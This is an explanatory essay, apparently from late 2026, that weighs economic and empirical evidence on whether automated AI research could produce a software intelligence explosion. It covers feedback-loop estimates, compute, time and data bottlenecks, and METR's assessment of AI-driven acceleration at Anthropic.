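The answer depends heavily on how fast AI software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year. They also list estimates of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest ones, both covering only the initial training stage. Other estimates, which cover all the stages of building a model, are 3.5 and 10 times a year. If research effort triples each year, these figures imply an r between 0.4 and 2.1. At the top of this range, a fourfold gain in research productivity would already give the loop a strength of 1.2, enough to sustain itself.

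Nobody outside the companies can narrow this range much, because the companies have published little about the compute they have used to train models since 2024. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much of a new model's improvement came from better software rather than more compute.

A company's research effort is also hard to add up because it combines people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues weight each by its share of spending. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this out because it was probably still a small part of the budget, but such rapid growth makes recent data difficult to use. Dividing software growth by effort growth gives r only while progress is steady. If effort jumps and its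 results arrive a year later, the calculation understates r until then.

The largest gap is in how much research a better model adds. A multi-year average can hide a recent change. Suppose research productivity doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last 4. The average strength would still be 0.56, but the strength over the last 4 points would be 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain from each point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

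They also suggest estimating this link from spending. Older data comparing larger models with longer running times imply that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30% more AI researchers. They multiply that figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, which no company has published, to get the effect on research as a whole. At 30%, the loop would sustain itself (r = 1) once that share reached about half. At 15%, it would barely do so even if the entire budget went on AI researchers.

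The choice of benchmarks in the index matters much more than its scale. If Epoch AI doubled every score, software progress would bring twice as many points, but each point would speed up research half as much, so the strength of the loop would not change. The choice of benchmarks matters because AI could become very good at work that a program can check automatically, such as making code run faster, while improving little at choosing research directions. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration confined to narrow abilities like these is more likely in the near term than one across all abilities.

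In METR (2026), a short note on their paper, Cunningham and co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), which Smith (2026) summarises in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Unlike Naam, Garicano and Imas find that AI progress has accelerated. But they also find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

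Neither finding rules out an explosion. Ideas getting harder to find means that β is above 0, which the optimistic models also assume. Some measures of progress automatically make each unit take more research effort than the last. On a scale like the ECI, where every 4.5 points take another doubling of software efficiency or training compute, each point needs about 17% more efficiency or compute than the last, even if r is well above 1. The effort needed per unit counts against an explosion only if it rises faster than the amount of research the improved AI can do.

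### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that machine intelligence will grow fast enough for long enough to leave humans far behind. He argues that such a strong claim about growth needs equally strong evidence. He gives several reasons to expect slower growth: good ideas become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually stop any improvement. He also argues that even exponential growth in computing power tends to bring only linear gains in what computers can do.

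Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, but an accelerating software loop needs only r above 1, which is less than his wording suggests. Several kinds of software appear to have met that condition for years while people did the research. The evidence for AI research itself is too weak to meet his standard or to show that the condition fails.

Thorstad's point about ideas getting harder to find matters most, because it determines the value of β. The usual evidence for it, including the chip industry's growing need for researchers, shows only that β is above 0. His argument requires β to be larger than λ, at least by the time AI can do the research. The chess estimate in Forethought's collection supports this, but most of the others do not.

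The model by Cunningham and colleagues already accounts for the objection about linear gains. In it, multiplying software efficiency by a constant factor adds a constant number of ECI points, but the loop can still speed up if each point increases research output by a large enough percentage. The shape of a benchmark curve doesn't show whether that increase is 15% or 2%.

Physical limits certainly exist, and the usual reply is that an explosion only has to last for a limited time. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to 0 on fixed hardware, since at the limit no amount of research would improve the software. But Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that limit lies just above the first AI systems that can replace human researchers. Humans were merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. Such an AI system will also probably take orders of magnitude more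 computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests software still has a lot of room to improve.

The acceleration could also end early without making much difference. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β starts at 0.3, so r starts at 2. The first doubling takes six months, and β rises by 0.05 with every doubling. The doublings stop getting shorter after the seventh, when the software is 128 times as efficient as at the start. Even so, the first ten doublings take 37 months, compared with 60 at the original pace. The doubling time does not return to six months until the software has improved about 8,000-fold.

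Many current forecasts require only a temporary acceleration. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects automated research to compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. That forecast could still be correct if r fell below 1 soon afterwards.

The reply works only if r stays high for long enough. Cunningham and colleagues describe how r might fall too soon, producing only a short acceleration that they call a "growth spurt". If AI cannot reduce some part of the computation a model needs, that part limits the total gain in efficiency. Ten doublings of efficiency would require that part to be less than 0.1% of the original computation. Some methods can also yield only small gains. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on the same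 chip.

Thorstad's hypothesis is also about intelligence rather than efficiency. If the relationship behind the ECI held over ten doublings, they would add about 45 points, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That would be an enormous improvement over the AI of 2026. But general intelligence has no agreed unit, so even a precise value of r would not show whether his hypothesis is true.

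## Can more AI researchers make up for scarce computing power, time and data?

More AI researchers could probably make up for scarce computing power early in an intelligence explosion, but nobody knows for how long. The most direct estimate, from August 2025, gives opposite answers depending on whether it counts computing power or large experiments. Training time and data seem more likely to slow the explosion than to stop it.

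The condition r > 1 assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort, even though each researcher then has half as much compute for experiments.

### A ceiling on speed

Machine-learning researchers rarely know in advance whether an idea will work. They train models with and without it and compare the results, which takes compute. A company with a million AI researchers and its old stock of chips would have far more ideas than it could test. The researchers could choose experiments more carefully and stop bad ones early, but once they had cut out the waste, extra researchers would add little. Progress would then slow, because each new idea that works takes more experiments to find.

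Economists describe this kind of limit with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and α is the weight of compute. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the scarce input caps output.

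Suppose the weights are equal and compute stays fixed at 1. If ρ is −0.2, the labour term L<sup>−0.2</sup> shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the bracket falls towards ½ and output rises towards (½)<sup>−5</sup>, or 32. If ρ is −0.5, the limit is (½)<sup>−2</sup>, or 4. The table shows how many times faster research becomes as labour grows.

| Increase in research labour | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
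|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 4.0 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | no ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the columns barely differ. With a million times the labour, they differ by a factor of 250.

Tom Davidson reviews estimates of ρ from other industries in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum speed-up of between about 2 and 100 times. Epoch AI's version of the objection uses an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. At that elasticity, even unlimited AI researchers would make software progress only about six times as fast.

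### What AI companies bought

Evidence from factories may not apply to AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use for 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. When compute gets cheaper, a company that can easily replace staff with compute should buy much more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix.

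With compute measured as plain computing power, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58. That would make the two good substitutes and leave research with no ceiling. A second measure divided research compute by training compute, to count experiments close in size to a company's largest models. It gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

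The same purchases can produce both results. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages and staff numbers stay the same, and a company buys four times as much compute. Compute per employee has quadrupled while its price relative to wages has halved, so the elasticity is 2. But suppose the company's models have also grown, so that an experiment near their size takes eight times as much compute. Each such experiment now costs four times as much and the company runs half as many, which implies an elasticity of ½.

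If the elasticity is above 1, the loop behind a software intelligence explosion speeds up when r exceeds 1. If it is below 1 and the number of experiments is fixed, the loop speeds up only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves. If the elasticity is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but r has to be higher, above 2 with equal weights.

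The data cannot show which version is right. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and all the variation in experiments per employee comes from staff numbers. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

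### Would experiments stay scarce?

Davidson replies in Forethought's note that researchers can run more experiments on a fixed amount of compute as AI software becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubles, they can train an experimental model to the same standard with half the compute, and so run twice as many experiments. If labour and experiments double together, it no longer matters how easily one replaces the other, and the loop again speeds up whenever r exceeds 1.

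The reply fails if the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest models. A company that becomes more efficient will also train a better large model, and its experiments will have to keep up with that model. Davidson answers that this objection wrongly implies that progress in algorithms should have slowed in the decade before he wrote. The largest training runs grew much faster during that decade than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell considerably.

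Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, responds that even "small" experiments have grown. A test on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small beside a full training run, but would have been enormous a few years earlier. The past decade is therefore good evidence that researchers don't need full-size experiments, but not that progress would have continued if their experiments had stopped growing, as they would with fixed compute.

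Davidson argues more convincingly against borrowing ρ from other industries. Economists often estimate it from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates also show easier substitution than short-run ones, perhaps because firms eventually redesign their work, as factory owners did when they reorganised production around electric motors. AI systems doing research might redesign theirs in days or weeks because they think very fast. The estimates also cover only additional workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

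These arguments leave the value of ρ uncertain. Davidson estimates it from the maximum speed-up he considers plausible. He finds a maximum below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this range on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a lower maximum. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could multiply effective training compute (compute times the efficiency of the software) by at least 100,000 within a year.

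### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Compute also affects which ideas researchers can recognise as good. Some improvements save the same share of compute in small and large training runs. Others are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with the size of the run.

The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is the most important example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments comparing it with its predecessor, the LSTM. In a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the same result. At 10<sup>17</sup> operations it needed 28 times as much, and by extrapolation it would have needed about 91 times as much at the size of the first transformers in 2017.

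The experiments come from a 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which also estimates the total gain from better algorithms between 2017 and 2025. Training became 21,400 times as efficient with the actual growth in compute, but only 155 times as efficient for runs held at 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The transformer accounts for nearly all of the smaller gain. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. So a large part of what looks like software progress depended on more hardware, which a software intelligence explosion would not have. These figures cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and nobody has comparable figures for the later stages.

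Davidson has changed his emphasis on this point. In September 2026, he wrote in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* that progress might be half as fast if training compute were held constant. That would halve r, which he thought could very plausibly block an explosion. By late November, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, he expected only a small effect. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. Compute grows much less in a few months than in eight years, so less of the gain they measure would come from running old ideas at a larger scale.

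AI researchers with small compute budgets would have trouble finding the next advance as important as the transformer, even though frequent measurement would make the historical figures more reliable. Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss this problem in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Suppose a company has 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year for research. A thousand researchers would get 10<sup>23</sup> each, and a million would get 10<sup>20</sup>. An idea might make training 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup> operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup>, figures that Davidson made up as an illustration. A researcher with 10<sup>20</sup> operations would see a gain of 10%, which careful tuning of the old method might match, and may well drop the idea. The million researchers could pool their compute for larger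 tests, but then most of them would be waiting for results.

Tests on small models can miss the value of an improvement such as multi-query attention, which saves memory in language models. According to Josephson, researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major concern, and its value became clear only as models grew. His team found that it did not make training more efficient for a model with 165 million parameters. But three other improvements together made training that model about 3.5 times as efficient, so researchers with little compute would still find some improvements that work.

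Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. Each increase in compute makes new ideas worth using, so an explosion that began with far more compute than companies have today might start with many such ideas available. Forethought therefore treats the past as weaker evidence both for and against an explosion.

### How short can a training run get?

Training a large model from scratch takes months, and the new model can't help with research until training is done. By Ord's theorem, any fixed minimum on training time rules out infinite capability. A three-month minimum would also slow a loop whose software could otherwise double in efficiency every few weeks.

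In a report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson conclude that training time is a real bottleneck but that workarounds are possible. A company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. Suppose the first run takes 90 days and efficiency doubles before each new run. If the company splits each doubling evenly between speed and capability, each run takes 29% less time than the last and still has 41% more effective compute. Ten runs then take about ten months, instead of two and a half years at 90 days each, and the last run takes four days.

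Training this quickly makes each new model weaker than it would be if every run were the same length. The tenth model gets 23 times the effective compute of the first, instead of 512 times. Companies can also improve an existing model without starting again, by training it further or giving it better tools, though those improvements may run out sooner. However short the training, someone has to test each model before relying on it to build the next.

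### Practice that a data centre cannot provide

AI systems also need relevant data to learn from. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI researchers shut in a data centre would not produce systems superhuman at everything. For most kinds of work, he says, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. Training on that is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. A more efficient learning algorithm does not help when the relevant data do not exist.

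Reed doubts that simulations could fill the gap, because AI systems can't judge success at a job they don't yet understand. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular coding test. Some information, such as how customers will respond to a new product, doesn't exist until someone tries to sell it.

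In Forethought's essay on data, Davidson replies by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm that trained it can learn both games. AI researchers could therefore look for an algorithm that learns from as few examples as people do, test it on many different digital tasks, and then apply it to other jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the algorithm would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. Reed anticipates this reply and asks how researchers could compare learning algorithms without realistic problems to test them on.

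Reed's argument is more convincing for other occupations than for the software loop, because AI research is the one job that AI companies can observe in full. But he also applies it to research. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says that much of the necessary skill is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and a delay of several years overall.

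Davidson accepts that data will slow the loop, for two reasons. Companies now improve their data by paying experts for demonstrations, but once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself. And when AI invents a new technique, there will be no tutorials or old programs to learn it from, whereas today's models learned about the transformer from millions of them. He expects each problem to lengthen every step by roughly the same factor, perhaps 50%, so each step would still be shorter than the one before. He would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long.

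The weak point is the assumption that the factor stays the same. When r is 1.2, as in the accelerating loop above, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If the data problem got just over 7% worse with each doubling, the acceleration would disappear. The problem could well get worse if AI systems find their work harder to check as it moves further from anything people have done. Forethought also thinks a lack of data could plausibly delay the start of the explosion, because companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgement.

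### A million copies of one researcher

Large numbers of AI agents may help less than one would expect from their number. Naam (October 2026) concluded in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running more agents in parallel mainly increases speed. The agents solve many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly as more are added and may stop altogether. He notes that experimental data are still scarce.

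One of his figures comes from OpenAI, where AI use per researcher, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If compute limited the number of experiments, the agents may still have been useful by making each one better.

Models of an intelligence explosion already assume diminishing returns from adding researchers. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers produce only about 4,000 times as much research. Naam thinks returns diminish far more steeply than that on hard problems. He could be right because copies of one model may all fail for the same reason, in which case a million of them do no better than one. If 100 agents instead each had an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one would succeed is 63%.

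Agents can even do worse together than alone. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which four agents had to agree on a decision. The evidence they all had pointed to the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, so better models may overcome much of this problem.

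The best evidence that more researchers can make up for scarce resources comes from mathematics. In 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, and many people credit a large swarm of agents. Patel expects AI research to reward the same persistence and knack for connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He argues that companies want methods that work, and that deep learning has advanced for over a decade without much new theory.

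The comparison leaves out the computing power needed to check ideas. Checking a formal proof takes little, so thousands of agents can try different approaches. But to check an idea about training, a company has to train a model, which takes much more. Large numbers of agents would therefore help AI research most if small experiments reliably predicted the results of large ones.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

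Companies could pick the most promising ideas from small training runs, try them all in much larger ones, and see how many still work. If most do, researchers with small budgets could make rapid progress.

A company could also randomly assign research teams very different amounts of compute and compare how much each team improves the software. Modest differences in compute would not be enough, because differences in talent or luck could easily hide the small gaps between the outputs predicted for different values of ρ. In the formula with equal weights, a team with a tenth of the usual compute keeps 32% of its output if ρ is 0, 28% if ρ is −0.2 and 23% if ρ is −0.5. With a thousandth of the usual compute, it keeps 3.2%, 1.0% or 0.4%, respectively.

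Another experiment would train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data, to measure how much the algorithms and the data each contribute. If better data account for most of the measured progress, forecasts that extend the trend beyond human ability become less reliable.

The largest of these tests would take as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them. Those companies already have much of the evidence that outsiders lack, and Davidson has asked them to publish it.

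## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of this conclusion. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Even if METR is right, one doubling of the pace is far less than an intelligence explosion, though the two can look the same for the first year.

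### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

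The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic makes about two years of its earlier progress in one year.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. To put many benchmarks on one scale, an analyst also has to assume how the difficulty of their tasks is distributed. That assumption matters most when models have nearly mastered a benchmark, as they have with more and more of Anthropic's, because the value of the last few points depends on how hard the remaining questions are. Other assumptions of this kind give estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions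 fit the data about equally well.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible. The public models alone could reflect a single jump in Anthropic's progress, with its Mythos model, and otherwise the same pace as before. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and notes that adding recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow, which may make the change look larger than it is.

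METR based its overall judgement of "around twice" on the index and other evidence. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a smaller speed-up for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published in December 2026, that better algorithms had contributed most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Both claims are consistent with METR's conclusion.

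METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

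### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept control of its conclusions. METR lists what it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Despite the redactions, readers can see the index result and how much it depends on the method, but not why METR settled on a figure near 2 rather than 1.3, or why it attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Informed people with access to the data made those judgements, but outsiders have to take them largely on trust.

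Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. Partway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities research. That check could have shown whether capabilities research was getting a larger share of compute, which would speed it up without help from AI.

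### From a doubled pace to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She estimates that AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, meaning that they work as if they could think, read, type and do everything else ten times as fast. This is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

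She reaches this figure in three steps.

1. **From capabilities to software.** Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so their growth rates add up. Cotra assumes that compute keeps growing at its old rate. Software then has to supply all of the extra growth, and must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
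2. **From software to researchers.** Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally and that either can make up for the other, the case in which ρ is 0. The pace of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace at double. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary speed-up at about 10.

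The table applies the first two steps to the range of figures in METR's study, assuming that software and compute each supplied half of the old growth.

| Overall pace compared with before | Software progress needed | Researcher speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
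| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Squaring magnifies every uncertainty in the estimate. The result also depends on the 50:50 split, and Kaplan's account suggests that software's share was larger. If software supplied 80% of the old growth, it has to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the total, which requires researchers to be only about 5 times as fast. The second assumption could also be wrong, in a way that raises the required speedup. If ρ is −0.5, which means compute is harder to replace, researchers have to be 42 times as fast to triple the pace of software progress.

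Cotra notes that a figure of about 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

There are good reasons to distrust such reports. In an experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer on tasks when they used AI, according to METR (2026). In a later survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. These were different people, but the contrast suggests that workers can easily overestimate how much AI helps them. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but the result was unreliable, partly because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

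Counts of code are only a little better. Anthropic's engineers produce about eight times as much code as they did before about 2025, but *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, researchers must be more than twice as fast. Others at METR disagree. The independent evidence therefore supports a speed-up of perhaps twofold much better than it supports a tenfold one.

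### Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- it observes or expects capabilities to progress twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and
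- the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up from one leading indicator in the private version.

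Neither METR nor Anthropic can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

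The wording of the threshold allows both readings. It compares today's pace with the fastest earlier pace, while METR compares it with an average that includes a slow period, so METR's figure of 1.9 may be too high for this purpose. But the threshold requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause.

A company that doubled its speed once and then held it there would meet the threshold, as would one at the start of an intelligence explosion. A doubling still matters for safety because it halves the time for testing each advance. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

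### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

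Claude writes more than 80% of the code that engineers merge at Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. AI writes most of the code at both companies, but only one reports a clear acceleration. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to the pace of research, as one would expect if writing code was not the slowest step.

The two companies may also differ less than their reports suggest. Each uses its own index, and the lower end of METR's range is close to steady progress. Even if progress is steady, AI may now supply part of the extra research effort needed to maintain that pace.

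Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a quite different account a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The situation may have changed since October, or he may have been describing help that keeps progress steady rather than speeding it up. Faster releases alone would not show which explanation is right. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) warns that releasing models more often can look like faster progress even if capabilities improve at the same rate.

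### Research without an answer key

METR's estimate covers "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. AI does much worse on work that lacks these. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

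On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. A human researcher can correct these mistakes, but a loop without people would pass them on to the next model.

Two studies from August 2026 show that how well AI does research depends heavily on the kind of task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The agents had a measurement for each behaviour, so they could see whether an idea worked. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

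In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested models' research judgement by asking them to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for people. Better models do not seem to be closing this gap. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

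These results fit the experiment with unpublished NeurIPS papers. They also fit what METR heard at Anthropic, which was that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". So far, AI seems to speed up research mainly by carrying out people's ideas faster.

### More discoveries in some fields than others

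If AI is speeding up research in general, the public record of discoveries should show it. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* looks for changes of pace in three areas.

The change is sharpest in computer security. The developers of OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI had found at least 18 of those 39. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used rose far less. In mathematics, METR found a likely acceleration that was hard to measure. Researchers posted 377 papers on combinatorics in January and 743 in July, but not every paper contains a discovery. Much stronger evidence has since emerged. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*.

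METR found no clear acceleration in the third area, making algorithms more efficient, which is the closest of the three to AI research. In one public contest, people try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. The training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but contestants credited AI in only five contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the gain. The chess program Stockfish has improved by about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change in that rate.

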